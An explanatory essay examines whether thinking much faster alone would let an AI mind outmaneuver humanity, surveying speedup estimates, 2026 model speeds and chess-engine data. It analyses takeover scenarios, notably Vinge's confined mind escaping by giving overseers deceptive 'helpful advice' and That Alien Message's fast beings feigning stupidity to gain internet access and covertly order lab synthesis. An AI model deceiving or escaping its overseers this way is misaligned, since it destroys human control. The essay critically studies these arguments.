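# Would thinking much faster be enough for a mind to outmaneuver humanity?

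## What is a speed advantage, and how large could it be?

A mind has a speed advantage over another when it does the same thinking in less time. The idea comes up mostly in writing about artificial intelligence, because a program, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware unchanged. Some writers conclude that a machine mind no cleverer than an ordinary person, but thousands or millions of times faster, could outmaneuver humanity, since people would seem almost motionless to it. Others answer that faster thinking would not by itself speed up laboratories, factories and governments. Speed estimates range from about ten to ten million times human speed, and much of that spread comes from people measuring different things.

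### The terms of the question

The *speedup factor*, written k, is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking that a mind does in one hour by the clock. An ordinary person has k = 1. *Calendar time* is time by ordinary clocks and runs the same for everyone. *Subjective time* is time measured by how much thinking a mind has done, so it equals k times calendar time. A mind with k = 100 that works on a problem from nine o'clock to ten does a hundred hours of thinking, or two and a half working weeks.

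The factor k measures *serial speed*: how quickly one chain of thought advances when each step needs the result of the last. More thinking per hour can also come from *parallel work*, which many minds or machines divide up and do at the same time. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. The distinction is easy to miss with computers, because hardware that could run one mind at a thousand times human speed could often run a thousand minds at human speed instead, usually with less trouble, but each of those minds would still have k = 1.

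In a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could exceed the human one. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and does best on problems that can be split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and far more capable per step of thought, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls "direct reach", meaning that they are good at different tasks, but they have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others.

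Asking whether speed *alone* is enough means holding three things fixed: ability per step of thought, starting resources and the number of minds. An example is one competent adult, with the savings and contacts of a competent adult, who thinks k times as fast as everybody else. To *outmaneuver* humanity means to gain and keep control over what happens, against people who try to prevent it. Making a fortune on the stock market would not count, and neither would a surprise move that people manage to reverse.

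Indirect reach complicates this a little. The restriction applies only to what the fast mind starts with, and it may use its speed to gain other advantages later. A win still counts as due to speed if the mind spends subjective centuries designing a cleverer successor and wins that way, but not if it begins with ten thousand copies of itself, because the copies are a separate advantage.

### Where "ten million" comes from

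The largest figure in common use is ten million. It comes from dividing the clock rate of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, by the firing rate of a busy neuron. The GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second (1 GHz), and the neuron fires about a hundred times a second (100 Hz). *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's chapter as giving the same ratio for the components of a machine and a brain, and as adding that machine components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons. Even as a comparison of clock and firing rates, the ten million figure is imprecise, because neurons typically fire at anywhere from 1 to 100 Hz, and dividing by 1 Hz gives a billion.

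The AI researcher Ege Erdil objects to the comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, arguing that a single clock tick accomplishes too little to count as a unit of useful thought. On the A100, a GPU that Nvidia makes, fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next level takes 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds however small it is, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work near its rated capacity. A typical large model has on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before it. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, one pass through the layers takes at least about 20 milliseconds.

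In those 20 milliseconds, a language model produces one *token*, which is a word or fragment of a word. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can write only 50 tokens a second in sequence, although the chip can serve many other users in the same time. Each token takes 20 million clock ticks, long enough for a neuron at 100 Hz to fire twice, so the clock's ten-million-fold speed advantage over the neuron does not carry over to the rate at which the model writes.

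Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second describes economical service on the GPUs of the time, not the fastest possible speed. It assumes 100 microseconds per multiplication for reasons of cost, since a faster pace would leave an expensive chip mostly idle. At his own minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second.

Defenders of the clock comparison reply that a single firing of a neuron is not a unit of useful thought either, so the correction has to apply on both sides. That is fair, but it only makes the ratio less informative. They also point out that a modern processor gives off tens of thousands of times more power per cubic centimeter than a brain does. Chip designers have usually used extra power to run the clock faster, so anyone who got the brain's methods to work in silicon should have plenty of room to speed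 them up. In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips sketched a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the network. He estimated that it would run at one to two million times the speed of a brain and need about 2,400 times the hardware that, according to rumor, ran one copy of GPT-4 at the time. Erdil called this speculative, partly because the layers of a network would still have to run one after another. The engineer doubted that anybody would build it, since slower hardware that many users share earns far more money.

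Erdil prefers to compare throughput, the total number of arithmetic operations per second, rather than speed. He estimates that a brain performs roughly 10^15 of these, which puts all of humanity at about 8 × 10^24. He suggests that if the world's AIs ever exceed that total by orders of magnitude, their cognition will have become faster than ours in some important sense. His objection to the clock ratio still holds, and throughput is the better measure for many purposes. But it doesn't measure speed, because a million minds at human pace have a million times the throughput of one person and no speed advantage.

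### The 10,000-fold figure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use a more cautious version of the division in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, which take one microsecond at a billion operations a second. A neuron firing at 100 Hz takes ten milliseconds per spike, so the transistor would do the same work 10,000 times faster.

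The passage drew heated criticism, part of which rests on a misreading. Some readers took "a thousand transistor operations" to mean all the computation behind a spike. A thousand would be absurdly low for that, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that they mean a thousand steps *in series*, with as many transistors as necessary working in parallel at each step. They add that the figure is not an estimate of how much computation a faithful simulation of a neuron would take. It also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand more steps in series, because biology tends to do things in parallel.

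They seem to be right on the narrow point. The speed of a chain of thought depends on the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and adding parallel operations at each step requires more hardware but doesn't necessarily slow the chain. But the argument is about a machine that nobody has designed, one that runs human-style thought in circuits built for that purpose. Readers may take the book's phrase "modern hardware" to mean present AI chips running present models, and for those the figure is far off. It is roughly a guess at how much faster than the brain a machine could be if someone knew what to build.

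The *If Anyone Builds It* page also combines speed with other advantages. It describes geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep or eat, can trade experiences and can copy themselves, an ability that "speed alone" excludes.

### How fast models run in 2026

Tokens per second for a single user measures serial speed, and for the leading models it has stayed near Erdil's 50. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 71 tokens a second on its page for GPT-6 Astra (Max), OpenAI's September 2026 model at its highest effort setting. It measured 62 for Anthropic's model of the same month, on the page *Claude Fable 5.1*. The successor, Claude Fable 5.2, has an optional fast mode, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

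Customers can buy much higher speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model that August, would run at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard rate. The service uses chips from Cerebras, whose design is relevant to the dispute about clocks. Cerebras explains that an ordinary GPU stores the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) in separate memory chips and has to move them to the processor for every token. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory directly beside its 900,000 cores. The gain comes from moving data over shorter distances, which is roughly what we would expect from Erdil's account of the delays.

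In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported that Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. GPUs have partly caught up. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports speeds of up to eight times the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra. The top speed would be somewhere above 500 tokens a second if the standard rate is close to the 71 that Artificial Analysis measured.

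The record for a small model is higher still. The start-up Taalas makes a chip with the language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently wired into it, and reports 17,000 tokens a second per user. That is 59 microseconds per token, less than Erdil allowed for a single matrix multiplication. But as Willison (2026) noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, the model dates from July 2024, and Taalas stores its weights at only 3 to 6 bits of precision. The chip shows how fast hardware can be, but it is a poor example of speed alone, because each step of the model's thought is clearly worse than a frontier model's.

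Any estimate of how much further this could go is a guess. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern lists about ten ways to reduce delay, from terser reasoning to chips with the model built in. He would not be surprised if a small programming job that took 1,500 milliseconds came down to about 10. Several of his methods shrink the model, and one runs ten copies and keeps the best answer, so some of that 150-fold gain would also mean a less able model or fewer copies working on separate tasks.

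### Why tokens per second convert poorly

The value of k that these rates imply depends almost entirely on which measure of human speed one picks. In a comment under his post, Erdil compares 50 tokens a second, which he reckons is about 20 words, with a fast typist's one word a second, and gets a factor of 20. On the same basis, GPT-6 Astra's 71 tokens a second come to about 28 words, so k = 28. People speak at two or three words a second, so using speech instead lowers k to about 11. Using the brain's computing power lowers it to less than 0.1, because Erdil estimates that a brain's 10^15 operations a second would be enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

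Tokens also don't represent a fixed amount of thought. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Astra used 54 million tokens to complete the tests behind the company's Intelligence Index. The company counted 110 million for Claude Fable 5.1. At nearly equal rates of tokens per second, Fable needs about twice as long as Astra for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that, when Astra came out, it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the company's coding index.

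Much of this text is reasoning that the user never reads. Astra at full effort takes 214 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, and 19.2 minutes to complete an average task in the index. The quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a small one on a low effort setting, takes 0.6 minutes per task because it does less thinking. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing tokens by output speed, so they exclude time an agent spends waiting for a program to run or a person to reply.

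A sounder way to find k is to divide the time a person takes on a task by the time the machine takes to do it to the same standard. If an index task would take a skilled person eight hours, Astra's 19.2 minutes would mean k = 25. Measured this way, k depends on the task as well as the mind. Erdil estimates that computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit integers. For chess in 1997, k was below 1, because an ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to match them. If the machine cannot do the task at all, k is undefined.

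For work that frontier models now do as well as a skilled person, an estimate that they are tens of times faster looks defensible, and perhaps a few hundred times faster on the ultrafast services. GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14 times as fast on OpenAI's Ultrafast tier as on the standard tier. Because the two tiers run the same model and differ only in speed, this comparison doesn't depend on an estimate of human speed.

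### What a speedup factor does to a day

In the table, k = 10 and k = 50 are roughly the present range, k = 10,000 is the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and k = 10 million is the unadjusted ratio of clock rates. k = 1,000 is a round number between the present range and the book's figure. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see.

| Speedup factor (k) | One calendar day | A 0.25-second human reaction | A four-month wait |
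|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 2.5 seconds | 3.3 years |
| 50 | 50 days | 12.5 seconds | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 4 minutes | 330 years |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 42 minutes | 3,300 years |
| 10 million | 27,000 years | 29 days | 3.3 million years |

*Subjective time for a mind with each speedup factor.*

These are years of unbroken thinking. A mind with k = 1,000 does 24,000 hours of thinking in a day. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need twelve years to do the same, so a mind that never rests has an advantage of about four times k over a working person.

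The last two columns show an advantage of speed and a limit on it. At k = 1,000, the mind has about four subjective minutes to consider a response while a person flinches, which is a great deal in a fight or a negotiation. But it would also experience a four-month laboratory trial as a wait of about three centuries, and the result would arrive on the same calendar date as it would for anybody else. What the mind could usefully do with those centuries depends on whether more time keeps improving the thoughts of a mind that is no cleverer than a person.

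## Why would speed alone be enough?

The case for speed usually begins with how slow people would look to a fast mind. The best-known example comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagines a *whole brain emulation*, a working simulation of one person's brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed (k = 10,000), it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a human friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall for what felt like several hours, with time to order another cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. At k = 1 million, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

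An emulation suits the question well because it has the ability of the person it copies and differs only in speed. Bostrom's figures are about right. A cup that falls one meter lands in 0.45 seconds, which at 10,000 times human speed feels like 75 minutes, rather than the several hours he gives. At a million times human speed, eight hours allow about 900 years of continuous thinking. At 10,000 times, an afternoon allows about twenty working years, enough for a thesis in mathematics, but a thesis that needs a summer of field work would still take a summer. Likewise, the emulation can order a replacement cup before the old one lands, but if the shop takes two days to deliver, the emulation waits 55 subjective years.

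Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses a similar picture to argue that AI is dangerous. He found that when he told people one story of how AI could go wrong, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he now starts with speed. He shows a slow-motion video, filmed from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. Then he asks listeners to imagine AI systems worldwide deciding and acting ten million times faster than people for one calendar year, or ten million subjective years. To such systems, people would be like plants or rocks, nearly stationary objects that could be useful as biofuel or a source of carbon. Human civilization shows little regard for plants, and Critch thinks a digital civilization could just as easily develop into one with no humans left alive.

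Critch has told about 30 people that AI is to humans as humans are to plants, and showed about half of them the video. All of them seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison, and those who saw the video seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. The trial was informal, Critch was both the persuader and the judge, and it tested the argument's persuasiveness rather than its soundness. One reader worried that such a vivid picture would make people forget how long physical processes take. Critch replied that it gives a newcomer a more accurate view than most arguments of its length. But he also wrote that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient, only "a big deal in a lot of scenarios".

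The video probably shows a smaller speedup than the roughly 100 times Critch described. A reader worked out that the camera recorded 1,300 frames a second and the video plays 50, a slowdown of 26 times. The reader added that the train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds if the slowdown were 100 times, and in a more believable 4.6 seconds if it were 26. By the rough measures available, a 26-fold speedup is about that of leading AI models in 2026. People would look almost motionless to a mind at that speed, but they are still in charge, so looking that slow to a machine evidently doesn't stop people from controlling it. This isn't a clean test, because today's models have weaknesses unrelated to speed.

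### The argument in four steps

Getting from "people look motionless" to "people lose" takes several steps, and most writers leave some of them out. Assembled from the various texts, the argument runs like this:

1. The fast mind does vastly more thinking per calendar hour than the people who oppose it.
2. More thinking yields better plans.
3. The mind can carry out its plans before people respond.
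4. So people cannot stop it.

The fourth step is meant to be the conclusion, but it also assumes that no precaution people took beforehand will stop the plan and that nothing they do afterward will reverse it.

Most of the argument in these texts supports the first premise. In a 2016 TED talk, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris supposed that circuits run a million times faster than biochemistry. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, reports his conclusion that a machine no smarter than a team of MIT researchers would then do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work every week. Harris asked how we could understand, "much less constrain", a mind that made this sort of progress. According to the transcript at Digitalcast, he said that machines would exceed us in ways we cannot imagine, and that this was "true by virtue of speed alone".

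The multiplication is correct, since a million weeks are about 19,000 years. But 20,000 years of *work* is only the first premise. Harris needs the second to call that work progress, and the third, which he doesn't mention, to conclude that we could not constrain the machine. An essay in Scientific American has the same gap when it argues that we won't be able to control AI systems because they will already have thought of anything we think of, "a million times faster than us". Thinking of a countermeasure first is a real advantage, but somebody still has to put it in place.

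The argument does not depend on a speedup as high as a million. A commenter on *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* points out that chips ten million times faster than the brain would still give a hundredfold speedup if we were 100,000 times worse than the brain at organizing the computation. This estimate starts from the clock ratio, which is a poor guide to the speed of thought, but a speedup of 100 is modest anyway, only a few times the present range. Several of Critch's readers thought ten million absurd, partly because of the heat such hardware would give off, but still found the argument mostly convincing at 100.

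The texts mostly support the second premise with common experience. People who get more time to prepare usually do better and make fewer mistakes from haste or distraction. A fast mind could consider every sentence from several angles, look up a fact and still seem to answer at once. This makes it plausible that more thinking helps, at least at first, but we can't infer from it how much a century of thought adds to a month of it.

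### Two ways to act before people respond

The third premise can hold in two ways. The mind may act too fast for anyone to react, or it may act at an ordinary pace without anyone realizing what is happening until it is too late.

The first way requires equipment that can keep up with the mind. Where such equipment exists, speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. A writer quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a fusion reactor, whose plasma is chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds. The control systems that hold it together aren't very smart, but they correct it fast enough that they don't need to predict it far ahead. A fly escapes a much cleverer person's hand in a similar way. The reactor's magnets and the fly's wings can both keep up with what controls them. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that a fast mind could cope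 with a slow world by being very tiny or by living in a virtual environment. A tiny body would move faster, but somebody has to build it first, and a virtual environment wouldn't let the mind affect anything outside it.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argues against the idea that people could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asks you to imagine being confined to your house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you. He has little doubt that within a few years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He calls such a mind "weakly superhuman" because it is only a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. This is the cleanest version of the argument because the prisoner is one person of ordinary ability with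 fewer resources than the masters, so speed is the prisoner's only advantage.

At k = 1 million, three years of the prisoner's time are about 95 seconds of the masters' time, about as long as they need to read one page. If they then spend an hour discussing the advice and acting on it, the prisoner waits 114 years for the result. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would allow about 500 of these hour-long exchanges, and the prisoner would have a century to prepare for each. Escape looks likely, provided the masters keep taking its advice.

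That condition matters because the masters carry out the plan themselves, believing that it helps them, so the prisoner doesn't need to act quickly. Success depends on how suspicious they are as well as on k, and escape would be much harder if they never followed the advice. Getting out of a house is also easier than outmaneuvering humanity. Once the masters notice the escape, they can look for the prisoner, which still has to gain control over people who now know that it is an opponent.

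One of Critch's readers argued that the fast side would have the advantage even without deception. In a war at k = 100, the slow side would get only about four days for every year its enemy gets, and keeping its plans secret wouldn't make up for that. This exaggerates the advantage, because it gives the fast side a year to *move* as well as think. If only thought is faster, both armies march at the same pace, but the fast side's generals have the equivalent of a hundred days to consider each day's fighting. That is still an enormous advantage in planning, but it can't supply troops that the fast side lacks.

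### An escape in three days

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is unusual in following a speed advantage all the way to victory. In the story, humanity lives inside a computer simulation run by beings for whom time passes far more slowly. These beings make contact by changing the brightness of stars, one star a second, with each change encoding one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. The next picture comes ten years later. To the senders these are successive frames of a video, but people have a decade to study each one, and by the fifth frame they can use their theory of the senders' physics to predict the picture almost exactly.

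After thousands of years, people realize that the senders are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that the senders are not very bright and begin planning to get out. They pretend to be stupid, learn the senders' psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. They read the senders' physics papers, solve the equivalent in the senders' world of the protein-folding problem (working out the shape a protein takes from its chemical sequence) and send disguised orders to laboratories. Finally, they pay an unsuspecting accomplice to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines, which build better machines, and without the senders ever suspecting anything, people can act in the outer world at a reasonable speed.

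The period from the first conversation to the end lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. That makes k about 60 billion, which is 6,000 times Critch's figure and six million times the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

| Event in the story | Time for humanity | Time for the senders |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between the early pictures | 10 years | 5 milliseconds |
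| Solving protein folding | About a century | 0.05 seconds |
| Working out the senders' network protocols | 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Learning their psychology and getting internet access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| First conversation to the end | 500 million years | 3 days |

*The story gives both times in the last row. In the other rows it gives one, and k = 60 billion gives the other.*

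Persuasion and network protocols account for 35 minutes of the three days. The story gives no timetable for the rest, but it has to include laboratory work and a parcel in the mail, which take as long for a fast mind as for a slow one, so most of the half billion years must be spent waiting. This helps the argument in one respect, because the plot would work with a much smaller k. At k = 10,000, a century of work on protein folding would take less than four calendar days, and half an hour of persuasion would give the fast mind nearly seven months to choose its words. The escape might take weeks instead of three days, but that would hardly matter if the senders really noticed nothing.

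The bigger difficulty is that the humans in the story have many advantages besides speed. Their average IQ is 140 on our scale, and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. A whole civilization works on the first messages. Later, most people go into frozen storage and leave the world to nine cloned supergeniuses known to work well together. New generations replace them until a hundred million people have served. The senders "weren't very smart" even apart from their slower time, and Yudkowsky acknowledges at the end that humanity was both smarter and faster. The humans do have handicaps, since they start without hands in the outer world and any powerful AI they try to build melts. But a reader who finds the escape believable can't tell how much of it is due to speed.

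The crew's advantage is that its work happens in sequence. Each generation can build on everything the one before it found out, and half a billion years of this fit into three days. The total amount of thinking is less impressive. Nine people over that period live through 4.5 billion years between them, and the eight billion people now alive do the same in about seven months.

The story's stated moral is about evidence, not speed. Yudkowsky wrote it to show that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that a better reasoner could learn far more from a few frames of video. One objection to *That Alien Message The Animation*, a 2024 film of the story, is that too many different worlds could have produced the same few frames.

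### What else the fast side is given

Critch's scenario also involves more than speed. His AI systems run "all over the world", so they are a civilization, and they *act* as well as decide ten million times faster. Communication between distant systems would seem slow to them, because even at the speed of light a signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which is almost eight subjective days.

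The comparison with plants has a similar problem. People can cut down a tree because they have brains and the tree has none, and because their arms move about as fast as their thoughts. A tree that grew faster would still be unable to plan. A woodcutter who thought 10 million times faster (k = 10 million) but had ordinary arms would wait 116 subjective days for a one-second swing of the axe to land. The woodcutter could still fell the tree, but a person in its place would see the axe coming at the usual speed.

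The *Scientific American* essay claims that a superintelligent AI could design an advanced airplane in about a second. It is easy to miss that this would require more than speed. At a million times human speed, a second is less than twelve subjective days, and no engineer of ordinary ability designs an airplane in that time. The task would take a much better designer, or a great many designers.

On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, though they don't claim that speed would be a machine's only advantage. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other societies without having different brains. The example shows that equal ability per step of thought doesn't guarantee safety. But the Spanish arrived with ships, steel and horses, which their opponents lacked, and a test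 of speed alone has to hold such starting resources equal. To use the conquest as evidence about speed, one would have to show that a fast mind could acquire comparable advantages before anyone stopped it.

| Version | k | Added to speed | Premises it argues for | Premises it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's emulation | 10,000 to 1 million | Nothing | 1 | None, since the passage makes no claim about control |
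| Vinge's prisoner | 1 million | Masters who follow its advice | 3, for escape only | 1 and 2 |
| Harris's talk, in Davey | 1 million | The ability of a research team | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Critch's video | 10 million | Many systems, and fast action | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| *That Alien Message* | About 60 billion | High intelligence, a civilization, dim opponents | 2 and 3 | 1, as part of the plot |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, at If Anyone Builds It | 10,000 | Copying and better thinking | 1, and 3 in part | 4 |

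*How each version relates to the four-step argument.*

### Which premises are in dispute

Few dispute the first premise when the opponent is a single person, since it then follows from the definition of k. The premise is much less secure when the opponent is humanity. Harris's machine does 20,000 years of work in a week, but eight billion people live through about 150 million years in the same week. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, because it can do the parts of a job one after another. But a single mind would need k = 8 billion to match eight billion people this way. Most human thinking has nothing to do with opposing a machine, so the dispute is about how much of it people could redirect to that purpose in time.

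Critics direct most of their objections at the third premise. A commenter at Understanding AI agrees that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but says somebody still has to build and test it. Weapons face the same limit. A pilot who thinks 100 times faster doesn't make a drone fly 100 times faster, which would take 10,000 times the kinetic energy. On another page of their site, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They maintain that a good reasoner can find ways around much of the waiting. Their example is a civilization of copies of people like Marie Curie and John von Neumann at k = 10,000, so it doesn't settle what one ordinary fast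 mind could do.

The fourth step is open to doubt even if the first three hold, because people can do some of their thinking in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company as a whole reacts slowly, but an employee can stop the thief at once by following procedures the company worked out months or years before. Limits on what a machine can reach could work the same way, with no human decision needed at the critical moment. But a fast mind would have a long time to look for gaps in those limits, and the people who set them could not know in advance which gaps it would find.

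How much that search would find depends on the second premise, which has the least support in the texts. Vinge imagined a prisoner who escapes by thinking for longer, but he doubted that a thousand years of thought would give a dog any human insight. A person starts with far more ability than a dog, but extra time might still not help with problems that are too hard for people.

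## Can longer thinking replace better thinking?

Vinge allowed that things might go differently for the dog if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. He distinguished his "weakly superhuman" prisoner from "strong superhumanity", which he found hard to describe but expected to be profoundly different. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence describe only the weak kind, and that the strong kind is the better guide to the future.

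The example is convincing about dogs, since a longer life wouldn't enable a dog to learn algebra. But it weakens the case for speed less than it seems to. A fast dog would face people, who can form plans that no dog can, whereas a fast person would face people with the same mental ceiling. If a plan is too hard for any human mind, neither side will find it. So the second premise of the argument for speed, that more thinking yields better plans, only has to hold within the human range, where it requires that a person with a century to think plan better than people with a week. The dog example is mainly a problem for more ambitious scenarios, in which the fast mind invents things that nobody of human ability could have invented in any amount of time.

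### Are people past the last threshold?

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan doubts that people have such a ceiling. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he compares minds to computers. A computer is *Turing complete* if, with enough time and memory, it can do any calculation that any other computer can. Egan's 1988 Amiga could do almost anything his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that all minds capable of abstract reasoning are similarly alike. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and know more facts, but with patience and a very large notebook we could understand whatever they told us.

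David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds a stronger version and calls people "universal explainers". *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Saying that we lack anything else implies that the world is not explicable, and he thinks that amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

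The two sides agree about the dog more than they seem to. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. That is more or less Vinge's rewired dog. On both accounts, the animal lacks the right program, and running the wrong one faster won't supply it. The two sides disagree about whether people will ever need a different program from the one they already have.

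A machine that can run any program won't necessarily ever have the right one. A commenter on Egan's interview points out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, yet Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger. Deutsch accepts something similar about people. He describes a man who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain that could certainly learn it, but who will never want it enough to go through the process. Memory is also a difficulty, because understanding may depend on holding many connected ideas in mind at once. Egan's notebook can store any number of facts, but it doesn't increase how many ideas a person can hold in mind. One participant in the forum discussion suggests that a child in kindergarten could learn every symbol manipulation in Boolean logic and still have no idea why he was doing any of it.

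If Egan and Deutsch are right, a speed superintelligence could eventually understand anything that a quality superintelligence could. If Vinge is right, it will never be able to think some thoughts. But a contest for control has deadlines, and neither view covers how long understanding takes. Egan's one exception is that his Amiga could not respond to outside events in real time. Deutsch concedes that people could not solve some traveling salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) in the age of the universe. He also expects people to use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking, which would remove the fast mind's advantage. They would have to do so soon, though, because at k = 10,000 each year of delay gives the fast mind another 10,000 subjective years.

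### More reasoning but no more information

How much a mind gains from speed also depends on how fast its environment runs. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that exchanges information with an environment, and varies the speed of each. If both run twice as fast, nothing changes except the time measured by an outside clock. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to process it, like an office worker whose slow colleagues start answering promptly.

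In the remaining case, the agent speeds up but the environment does not. The agent can reason for longer about each observation, but if the environment supplies r observations per calendar hour, an agent running k times faster receives only r/k per hour of its own time. By any given date, it has seen no more than a slow agent in the same position. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, since reflection is a key part of intelligence. He also suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information, though he finds this much less clear.

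A mind with k = 1,000 that learns about the world from a daily newspaper has 2.7 subjective years to study each issue. In the first subjective week or so, it might notice a contradiction between two articles that every other reader missed. But if three explanations of an event all fit everything in the paper, rereading it won't show which one is true. The mind can choose cleverly what to find out next, for instance by running an experiment, but then it has to wait for the result. This limit matters much less in mathematics and some kinds of programming, where the problem statement contains nearly everything one needs.

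The mind also needs a way of thinking that makes good use of the time. Many AI programs use *anytime algorithms*, which produce better results the longer they run. In simple, well-defined settings, usually search and planning, some algorithms would reach the best possible answer with unlimited computing. In more realistic settings, usually ones that involve learning, Hutter says that they *saturate*, meaning they stop improving before they reach the best answer. People can saturate too, for example when they lie awake over the same decision night after night without making progress.

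Some problems limit how well anyone can do. In tic-tac-toe, a player who knows the optimal strategy gains nothing from more time to think. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end is infeasible, so players can only get closer to it. Hutter doubts that people are near such a limit in the real world, if there is one, but he can't rule it out. Even when competitors are all near the limit, he points out, a tiny margin could still decide which of them survives.

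### What a doubling of time is worth in chess

Chess engines allow an unusually clean test of speed alone. When a program plays against itself with more time on one side, both sides have the same ability per step. Chess also favors thinking, because both players can see the whole board and neither has to wait for information.

Testers report the results in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a draw counts as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) puts a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200, a world championship contender at 2800 and the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544.

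*Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, gives the results of 3,000-game matches between two copies of the engine Komodo 9.3, one of which had twice as much time as the other.

| Thinking time, compared with the shortest | Gain from the latest doubling (Elo) | Sum of gains (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 | 144 |
| 4 times | 133 | 277 |
| 8 times | 112 | 389 |
| 16 times | 101 | 490 |
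| 32 times | 93 | 583 |
| 64 times | 73 | 656 |
| 128 times | 59 | 715 |
| 256 times | 51 | 766 |

*Komodo 9.3 against itself. Each gain comes from a separate match.*

The first doubling gave the slower-playing copy an expected score of 70%, and the eighth gave it 57%. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* shows the same decline for Stockfish 9. Doubling the time added 109 points in games at 40 moves in 15 seconds, and 45 points at 40 moves in 20 minutes. The second figure comes from only 100 games and could easily be off by nearly 40 points either way.

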